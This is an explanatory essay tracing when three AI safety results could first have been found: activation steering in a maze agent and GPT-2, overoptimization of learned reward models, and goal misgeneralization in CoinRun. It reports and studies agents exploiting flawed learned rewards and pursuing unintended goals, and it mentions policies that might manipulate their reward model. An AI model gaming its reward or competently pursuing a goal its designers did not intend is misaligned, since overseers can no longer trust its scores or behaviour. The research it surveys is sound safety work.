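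In January 2023, Alexander Turner, who proposed and supervised the project, looked for vectors that would affect other behaviour but found none. Weeks later, a colleague argued that if the method was any good, there should be more than one vector. After five minutes' thought, Turner took the agent's activations for a maze in which it could get further into the top-right corner and subtracted its activations for the original maze. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did little. Combining it with the cheese vector produced both effects at once. A reader pointed out that this vector, too, might work through perception, by making the agent act as if a path to the corner existed.

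Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other 14 agents, and it worked on every one that ever went out of its way for cheese, though one case was ambiguous.

It also took very little effort. The blog post describes the method as "the dumbest, easiest first approach", tried on the first network the team loaded. The main decision was which layer to use, and Turner made it by trying them all, so hindsight is less of a worry here than with sparse autoencoders.

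### Weddings in GPT-2

The team moved on to language models within weeks. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-2-XL, the full version of GPT-2. To make the model more affectionate, the team ran it on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations at one layer from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength, and added the result to the activations near the beginning of the user's text. GPT-2 had continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but after this change it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

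That was the best of three attempts, but the team also measured the effect systematically. Adding a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank at the best layer produced wedding-related words in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. The vector improved GPT-2's predictions on sentences about weddings and made little difference to their quality on other sentences. In a test of nearly 30,000 factual sentences, the steered model gave the right answer almost as often as the unsteered model.

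Steering worked better for weddings than for other single words. Vectors for those words made completions on topic only 5 to 20% more often, and the one for "art" didn't work at all. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced rather unloving text. The team spent an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2 write in French but didn't find one.

The wedding vector worked even at the first layer, where the activations are still close to the word's embedding, so adding it there is probably much like adding the word "weddings" to the prompt. Steering at later layers more clearly changes something the network has computed.

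### What was missing in 2019

| Ingredient | Maze agent | GPT-2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Method | word vectors 2013, faces 2015 | the same |
| Test system | training algorithm 2017, network design 2018, maze generator December 2019, the agent itself 2021 | November 2019 |
| Computing power | about a day on one data-centre graphics card to train an agent | one graphics card |
| Measurement | which way the agent turns at a fork | a count of wedding-related words |

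The wedding experiment was therefore feasible in November 2019, three and a half years before it appeared. Turner and colleagues used a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but GPT-2-XL takes up only about 6, and a gaming card from 2017 had 11. They used newer models in their later tests on toxic language and film reviews, and they used a newer model to score some of the topics, but the basic finding does not require newer models.

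The earliest possible date for the maze experiment is harder to establish. Its maze generator belongs to Procgen, a set of games that OpenAI released in December 2019, and a capable student could have written one earlier. But the experiment also needs a small agent with two competing goals, and nobody had trained one. If an agent whose only goal is cheese stops going to it after an edit, the edit may have broken the agent. The maze agent went competently to the corner instead, which showed that the edit had changed its destination and left its ability to navigate intact.

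Langosco and colleagues' agents first appeared in 2021, so the delay for the system that Mini and colleagues used was under two years. But such an agent doesn't require advanced AI. A researcher could have built one on purpose in 2019 by rewarding it for two kinds of object, but nobody had a reason to want one.

Image researchers arguably already had the technique, including the subtraction, the averaging and the edits to inner layers. The door that Bau could not make appear in the sky closely parallels the maze locations that the agent would not go to. But image researchers were not interested in the goals of agents. In the nearest earlier work on an agent, from 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI analyzed in detail a network that played CoinRun, then edited its weights by hand so that it no longer detected certain hazards.

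The evidence that somebody could have thought of activation steering earlier is even stronger for language models. Plug and Play Language Models came out in the same winter as the full GPT-2 and controlled the topic of GPT-2's output by changing the model's activations. The 2023 method is simpler and needs less compute, but it did not provide a new kind of control. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues came even closer to that method by using optimization to find fixed steering vectors for GPT-2.

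More capable models may have helped inspire the idea. The blog post credits work from December 2022 by Collin Burns and colleagues, who looked for a direction in language models' activations that separates true statements from false ones. That research made sense only once language models were good enough to encode many facts. Still, anyone who had seen the smile vectors could have had the same idea, and a researcher who already had an agent could have tested it in an afternoon.

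A maze experiment run before 2020 might have drawn little notice, since the actual one got far less attention than steering did once it worked on chatbots. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) trace steering back to image generators and the sentiment neuron, but their count of conference abstracts from 2020 to 2025 shows its share growing as language models came to dominate the field. The best-known demonstration came in 2024, when Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder feature to make a version of Claude that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner later complained that people rarely credited the maze and GPT-2 papers.

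Part of this was fashion, but chatbots also gave researchers more worthwhile things to steer. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. GPT-2 doesn't refuse anything, so nobody could have found that direction in 2019. An early steering paper would still have supplied the method and some evidence about how networks represent goals, when discussion of learned goals was almost entirely theoretical.

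### The dispute over earlier work

The post announcing the GPT-2 results appeared on an alignment forum in May 2023, and commenters argued about how novel the work was. One critic, who had been looking for a December 2022 paper by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, asked for a fuller account of related research. The post covered that paper in one sentence of a footnote. Ilharco and colleagues had subtracted a model's weights before extra training from its weights afterwards and used the difference to add or remove skills.

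Part of the complaint was a misunderstanding, because a confusing break in the text had hidden much of the list of 14 earlier papers. A defender of the post also pointed out that the method from Ilharco's group requires training on a lot of data, whereas activation steering needs only a few runs of the network.

A second critic made a stronger case, arguing that modifying weights and modifying activations are variations on one idea, and that finding a direction by averaging is much like finding it with a single step of training. Most of the earlier research was on images, and the critic thought the post had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use while calling them a new way of interacting with language models. The critic said this would give readers who knew only the forum the wrong impression. The first critic asked what people should conclude about the forum's judgement if academics with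 no particular concern about AI risk had already published a similar idea.

The second critic seems right about the history. The post cited word vectors and smile vectors, and its narrower claim to be the first to steer a language model this way without optimization may well hold. But the team had not started from that literature. In its March post, it asked, "Who cares about a lit review or some fancy theory", when one can try something interesting immediately. That attitude got the experiment done within days, but it also helps explain how a field could go for years without noticing that researchers in neighboring areas had most of what it needed. Both critics wanted a direct comparison with other methods, and the comparisons that followed were unfavorable.

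### How reliable steering turned out to be

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested a dozen ways of making two of Google's small Gemma models include a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. Asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.239 for steering with the difference between average activations and 0.165 for steering with sparse autoencoder features. A vector strong enough to force the concept into an answer tended to make the answer less relevant to the question.

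The same difference vectors were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, slightly better than asking a language model. So the directions contain the right information, but problems arise when researchers use them to steer a model.

Prompting also improved with model size. Its average score rose from about 0.71 on the Gemma model with 2 billion weights to 1.07 on the one with 9 billion, while the difference method stayed at 0.24 on both. GPT-2 was much worse at following instructions than either Gemma model, and the finding that prompting usually beats steering depended on models that follow instructions well. In 2019, steering would therefore have looked better compared with prompting than it does now, and researchers could easily have been too optimistic about it.

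Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and ordinary training, on the same two Gemma models. Some forms of steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but each of these also did more damage to fluency, general ability or safety. One practical advantage of steering is that users can adjust its strength smoothly.

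In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) studied behaviours closer to the concerns of safety researchers, such as flattery, refusal and a stated wish to avoid shutdown, in four chat models. Raj picked the strongest setting that seemed to reduce accuracy on three standard tests by no more than a fixed amount, then checked it on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. The one-point figure is probably too low, because Raj required statistical confidence that the loss was below the limit, which is hard to establish with 1,200 to 1,500 questions per test. The changes in behaviour held up well, and random directions of the same size did not produce them. But settings that passed could still harm abilities that the three tests didn't cover.

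Several papers from 2026 try to predict when steering will fail. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes most of the unreliability to training examples whose activation differences point in inconsistent directions, so their average represents none of them well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* reports that steering works better when the activations for positive and negative examples are clearly separated. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the most common failure involved prompts whose activations already pointed away from the steering direction before steering. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model did not represent the concept in that context.

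Researchers could have run all these checks on GPT-2, since the checks need only recorded activations and some geometry. The maze agent had already shown similar problems on a small scale, with vectors that worked in only one direction and targets that it would not approach. The strongest argument against steering comes from comparing it with prompting, but the maze agent takes no prompt, so the practical alternative is to retrain it.

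## Overoptimization of rewards learned from preferences

Retraining an agent requires a reward, but for many tasks nobody can write one down. Since 2017, researchers have often trained a network to predict which behaviour people prefer and used its predictions as the reward. Companies now train chatbots in a similar way. The predictions are imperfect, so an agent that raises its predicted reward far enough can start doing worse at what people wanted. Safety researchers saw this in Atari games in 2017 and 2018, but nobody measured it across many models until 2022. The 2022 study needed a program to replace human judges, which the Atari researchers had already used.

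### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward model, a network that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. The model gives every moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. If the totals for two clips are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

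*P*(1 over 2) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952. If the totals are 2 and 1, it gives the first clip a 0.73 probability of being preferred. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of −log *P*(the clip the person chose) over all comparisons. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Meanwhile, the agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the network's output as its reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

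The proxy reward is the score from the learned reward model, and the gold reward is the standard that score is meant to track. The two can differ because the reward model is trained on only a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons and must extrapolate to all other behaviour. It will score some behaviour too highly, and training moves the agent towards that behaviour. Overoptimization means increasing the proxy reward so far that the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall. The cause is an error in the reward, which distinguishes overoptimization from cases where an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

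Economists have known a general version of the problem since 1975, when Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized it in 1997. The usual wording is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

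In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, of which the regressional and extremal kinds matter most here. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height correlates only imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidate will usually be a worse player than their height suggests. In the extremal kind, strong selection reaches unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. The question and some candidate answers were therefore already in print for anyone working on learned rewards in 2018.

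### Sightings in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues normally collected new comparisons throughout training. To test how much this mattered, they also trained agents with a fixed reward model, learned only from comparisons collected at the start. In Pong, the fixed model captured only part of the game, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, playing extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that clips of its early play don't cover, and the model's predictions may be useless there.

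Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games and gave the agents recordings of expert play to start from. To check the quality of their reward models, they froze the models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, even though having a complete reward from the start should have made learning easier. Charts of the training runs show the predicted reward climbing while the game score collapses.

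Most of the labels in the 2018 study came from a program that compared two clips and preferred the one that had earned more points in the game. The tests that produced the strange Pong agents also used synthetic labels, 5,500 per run. Ibarz and colleagues used up to 6,800. They ran a smaller set of experiments with human contractors, who got about 5 to 10% of their labels wrong and sometimes wanted something other than points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't punish, and the agent became passive.

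With synthetic labels, the researchers knew the gold reward exactly because it was the game score. No human had judged anything, so human error couldn't explain a gap between the learned reward and the gold reward. Ibarz's group suggested that their models often got the timing of a reward slightly wrong, and that in some games an agent could exploit this. When they kept collecting comparisons during training, any trick the agent had discovered soon lost in the comparisons, and the persistent failures disappeared.

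By the end of 2019 researchers were searching for such failures. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues used a learned simulation of the environment to generate behaviour that the reward model would score as highly as possible. They asked a simulated user to label the results and retrained the model on the answers before any agent acted on it. They tried this on handwritten digits, a navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task their agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. The experiments tested a way to repair a reward model, but didn't measure how far anyone could safely optimize an unrepaired one.

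### The first curves from language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (September 2019), training GPT-2 on people's choices between continuations of a passage. They first tested it on a mock task, replacing the human judge with a small classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The classifier always chose the continuation it rated as more positive. The policy was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights. Between 20,000 and 60,000 simulated choices were enough to do nearly as well as training on the classifier's own score.

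A language model trained only to maximize a score soon writes nonsense, so Ziegler's group subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. To calculate the divergence, one divides the probability that the trained model gives a text by the probability that the starting model gave it, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over many texts written by the trained model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the mock task, the group aimed for 8 nats.

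In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured an overoptimization curve using human judges. They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts against the same reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. They noted that the same thing happens with ROUGE, an automatic score based on overlap with a reference summary, and that a robotics group had reported similar behaviour in 2019.

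That curve covered a single reward model. Showing how the effect changes with model size or the amount of data would have required repeating the exercise many times, and collecting the training data alone had taken thousands of hours of labelling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this as the reason researchers had never carefully measured overoptimization, though they had often observed it.

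They used a model instead of people to judge answers. They took a reward model with 6 billion weights and defined its score as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights on the rest, and optimized a policy against each one. Since the gold model could score any answer for very little money, they could keep measuring the gold reward however far they optimized a policy.

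They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, involves no training of the policy at all: it writes *n* answers to the same prompt, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the gold reward of the starting policy at zero, they fitted

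*R*(best-of-*n*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

*R*(reinforcement learning) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

with separate values of α and β for each method. α describes the early gain and β the damage that builds up later. Under the first formula the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Under the second it peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and takes about 2.7 times that distance to return to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, so the fit alone would prove little. But they had settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

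Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold reward fell, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, but proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion weights started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty, which earlier projects had relied on, had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, though Gao's group warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

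### Choosing the best of 1,000 by hand

A simple calculation shows how much of this happens without a neural network. Suppose that each answer's gold reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that its proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise from the same distribution. The policy writes 1,000 answers, and the one with the highest proxy reward is selected.

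1. The variances add up, so the proxy has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The winner's proxy reward is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.
3. Gold and noise contribute equally to the variance, so on average each supplies half of the winner's score. Its gold reward is about 2.3.
4. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which for 1,000 is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats.

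| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The winner's gold reward is always only half its proxy score, and the gap grows with the number of answers, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Someone who trusted the proxy would overestimate the winner, but would still be right to prefer 60,000 answers to 1,000, because the gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that when the gold reward and the noise are independent and normal, the expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy, with a slope equal to the gold reward's share of the total variance. More noise reduces the slope but can't make it negative.

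Their own curves did turn downwards, so something other than ordinary noise must have been at work.

### What makes the gold reward fall

One possibility is that the noise has a different distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and noise, but lets the noise follow a power law, in which enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If the noise has thicker tails than the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. The winner among a few options is usually good, but among millions, one will have an error large enough to make it win whatever its quality, so the winner's expected gold reward falls back towards the average. It normally won't fall below the average, because an independent error is no more likely to favour a bad option than a good one.

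For the result to be worse than the starting point, the proxy has to reward something that does harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how this can happen without noise. In its example, the owner of a website that recommends content values the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The owner can easily measure only the first two and tells the system to maximize those.

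Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. The system then keeps shifting attention the same way, and the total falls. It is back to 16 when the amounts are 7, 7, 1 and 1, and about 14 when nothing is left for diversity and well-being, which is less than at the start. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.

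Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually make the system's owner worse off, whatever optimization method the system uses. The first condition is roughly that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one of the things missing from the proxy can get bad enough to outweigh the gains. Diminishing returns are a large part of the reason. As revenue grows, for example, each further increase is worth less to the owner, until it no longer makes up for the diversity lost.

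They also show that the owner can avoid the decline by revising the proxy often enough, provided the system changes the world slowly and without waste. Collecting fresh comparisons during training had worked similarly for the Atari agents. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement-learning formula that retraining the reward model *k* times along the way would raise the final gold reward by β*d* log *k*, assuming the coefficients stay the same each time.

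The omission can be very small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should pass through an intermediate goal to reach a final one, after which it has to wait a long time. If the proxy reward for the intermediate goal is just a twentieth of the reward for the final goal, the agent earns more proxy reward on average by staying at the intermediate goal forever than by going on to the final one.

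Gao's group attributed most of the decline in their experiments to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, a proxy might learn that longer is always better, and heavy optimization would select for length well past the point where it helps. They had seen policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones. The frozen Atari models probably failed in a related way, since the agents found behaviour that the labelled clips did not include. All of these explanations can apply to systems that don't understand language.

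### Why nobody measured it in 2018

In Atari, the game supplies the gold reward, whereas language experiments had to train a model to serve as one. "Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) trained reward models on synthetic labels, showed agents exploiting them, and plotted the learned reward alongside the game's. Extending this work into a study like "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) would have required training reward models of several sizes on different amounts of data, freezing each one, and recording where the gold reward peaked and how it declined as the agent optimized the learned reward.

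This experiment would have used no human labels, which were cheap for Atari anyway. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and that a day of computing for one training run cost $25. Six sizes of reward model, five amounts of data and five repeats would make 150 runs, or about $3,750 at that price. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the *B-Pref* benchmark around simulated judges, including ones that make mistakes or give the most weight to the end of a clip. They ran it on a gaming graphics card from 2017, and noted that earlier researchers had already simulated human judges by consulting the true reward.

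A reward model does need some minimum accuracy before overoptimization can be measured. Gao and colleagues also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million weights, but left them out because they predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Optimizing such a proxy neither raises nor lowers the gold reward. The experiment therefore does depend on model capability, but the threshold varies with the task. The Atari reward model had four small convolutional layers and, going by its published dimensions, fewer than a quarter of a million weights, yet agents trained with it beat human players at Pong and Enduro.

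The experiment was therefore feasible in games by 2018, arguably in 2017, and in language, on a smaller scale, by September 2019. The mock task of Ziegler and colleagues had nearly everything the experiment needed, including a classifier as the gold reward, proxies trained on the classifier's choices, and a policy whose KL divergence they measured and controlled. They used the task to study how many labels the method requires. If they had kept one proxy fixed and let the KL divergence rise well past 8 nats, they might have had an overoptimization curve three years early. They had also released code for the 124-million-weight model, so an outsider could have tried the experiment.

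Unlike the language researchers who analyzed word embeddings, these researchers were thinking about safety. Both Atari papers cite earlier work on reward hacking, and Christiano, Leike and Amodei were among the best-known safety researchers of the time. They wanted a method that worked, and they already knew how to avoid the mistake of using frozen reward models. Ibarz's group labelled their chart of the failures as "contrary to our method". Once new comparisons had fixed the problem, they had little reason to study how bad it could get. The question became more pressing when companies began to train products on large, fixed sets of comparisons.

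Research fashion probably mattered too. Measuring how a result changes with model size became common after OpenAI published its scaling laws for language models in 2020, although Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had published similar curves in 2017. A safety researcher in 2018 was less likely to think of fitting an equation to measurements of a failure.

An Atari study might not have produced smooth curves like those from language models, which are averages over many prompts. Repeated runs of the same game can differ a great deal, and each of the 2018 charts showed a single run. An agent's performance may also collapse suddenly when it finds a loophole, and in 2022 Alexander Pan and colleagues found such sudden changes in some reinforcement-learning environments. A group in 2018 might have found differently shaped curves in three games and no formula to describe them. They could still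 have reported how the peak moved as they added labels or enlarged the reward model, which someone training a system on a fixed set of comparisons would have wanted to know.

### What language models added

Overoptimization had already appeared in small networks trained on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, so language models were needed only to study it in a realistic setting. Gao's group used the same prompts and training methods as InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, so companies could apply the findings to systems they were building. It would have been hard to persuade those companies with results from an Atari game such as Hero.

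The other gain was that the proxies could span a thousandfold range of sizes while learning from the same kind of text, so their curves could be compared directly. An Atari reward model with 3 billion weights would have been pointless in 2018. Language models also start from a competent policy, which is a sensible point from which to measure KL divergence. Most Atari agents start from random play, though agents first trained on expert recordings could have been used.

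The gold model was a compromise even in 2022. It was a network from the same family as its proxies, so it may have shared some of their mistakes, and Gao and colleagues listed this as a reason the results might not carry over to human judges. They also couldn't study cases in which the judges themselves are wrong. In 2017, for example, a simulated robot hand trained on human comparisons learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold reward based on those judges' choices would have counted that as success.

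Recent work suggests that much of the behaviour is simpler than language. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons, which the 2022 formulas had left open. They imagined a large pool of answers whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the KL divergence that the policy may use up, and *p* the share of answers that suit a given prompt, they proved that

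average gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

The *K* in the formula limits the gain from selection. In the worked example *K* is 5.9, so no method could gain more than about 3.4. Choosing directly by the gold reward would gain 3.24, and choosing by the noisy proxy gains 2.3. The data also limit the gain, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. The policy has no information about the rest, so at most it can find the best of those 2*M*. The highest of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If the gain followed that rule exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

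Aouad and colleagues then tested the rule on real reward models. A gold model with 70 billion weights labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on different amounts of this data. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* could reach with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the predicted rule explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to *M* explained 57.1%. The logarithm fit slightly better than the predicted rule when the labels were noisy. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger proxies. Overall, the results are strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but the exact formula is less certain.

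Anyone could have proved the bound, or simulated noisy comparisons between normal draws, long before 2018, but they couldn't have known that trained reward models would behave so much like the simulation. The bound is only an upper limit on what a policy can gain, so it explains why the gold reward levels off but not why it falls.

One part of the subject could not be studied without more capable models. A policy could in principle recognize that a reward model is judging it and work out how to manipulate the score, which Manheim and Garrabrant classed as adversarial Goodhart. An Atari agent can find a loophole by trial and error, but it has no concept of a reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for this kind of manipulation and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of it.

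## Agents that learn the wrong goal in CoinRun

Overoptimization begins with an error in the reward, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward if another goal would have earned just as much during training. In 2021 a small group demonstrated this in CoinRun with an agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it. CoinRun had been free to download since December 2018, and other researchers had proposed such experiments in September 2019, so the delay was short and its causes are easier to date than usual.

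### One reward, two goals

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) describes OpenAI's CoinRun as a deliberately simple game. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The agent gets a fixed reward for collecting the coin and no other reward. The designers wanted the agent to collect the coin, but an agent whose only goal is to reach the right-hand end earns the same reward in every level.

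Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a definition that compares the agent's policy with the best policies for two rewards, the intended reward *R* and some other reward *R*′:

in training: agent's policy ≈ best policy for *R*′ ≈ best policy for *R*

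in new situations: agent's policy ≈ best policy for *R*′ ≠ best policy for *R*

Goal misgeneralization differs from a faulty reward, which gives high scores to bad behaviour, as when OpenAI's boat circled a lagoon for points. An agent that has learned the wrong goal gets a low score when it behaves badly, but by then training is over and the score no longer changes the policy. Because the reward is already correct, rewriting it wouldn't help. The designers have to add training situations in which the intended and learned goals lead to different behaviour.

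### From a worry to an experiment

People concerned about AI risk had discussed versions of this problem online since at least 2016. In February 2018, Paul Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which an agent becomes incompetent in a new situation, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues something unintended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., June 2019) was the first full treatment of the problem. It examined what objective a trained model would have if the model were itself an optimizer, and how that objective would differ from the training objective. In August 2019, Mikulik, who co-wrote that paper, separated failures of capability from failures of objective in a short post, *2-D Robustness*.

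Hubinger then published *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), a list of experiments that people could run straight away. One was to train an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives would lead to different actions. Later in September, Hubinger sketched a version with mazes in which a green arrow marks the exit during training but appears somewhere else during testing. Within days, Matthew Barnett proposed a game with keys and chests.

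The first results came 20 months later. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had each thought of demonstrating the problem, and they met through the AI Safety Camp, which organises small research teams. Lee Sharkey suggested using OpenAI's Procgen games and came up with the CoinRun test. Their paper (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) appeared in May 2021. They later adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah, who had advised them, and published an expanded version under that name in 2022.

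### What the agents did

Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one data-centre graphics card. They then placed the coin at a random reachable spot in each level. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. It usually left the coin behind unless it happened to bump into it.

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can still get the coin often. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a program that randomly moved or jumped to the right, with no input from the screen, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

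The group also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. Even at 2%, the number of runs in which the agent ignored the coin and reached the end fell to roughly a third. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

Three other experiments used Procgen mazes:

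| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| A yellow gem anywhere | A yellow star and a red gem | Almost always went to the star |
| Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The first row describes the kind of agent that Mini and colleagues later steered. The second has no right answer, because training never showed whether colour or shape mattered. In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one was a good strategy, but half the keys in the test were useless. The agent sometimes even tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen, and left the remaining chests unopened.

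### Earlier sightings, and the Atari agents of 2015

In 2018, several groups studied how reinforcement-learning agents cope with new situations, but they focused on overfitting, in which an agent does well on its training levels and poorly on others. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined when agents memorize their training and when they generalize. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a rebuilt version of the Atari game Amidar whose settings researchers could change. Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting in CoinRun with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and still detected it with 16,000.

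An agent's score can drop because it has become incompetent or because it is competently doing something else, so someone has to check what it does to tell which. Even someone looking for a wrong goal couldn't have found one in the CoinRun study, because the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels and the coin was always on the right. But Cobbe and colleagues had also made a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered around each level. Putting an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun into one of those levels would have been a crude version of the 2021 test.

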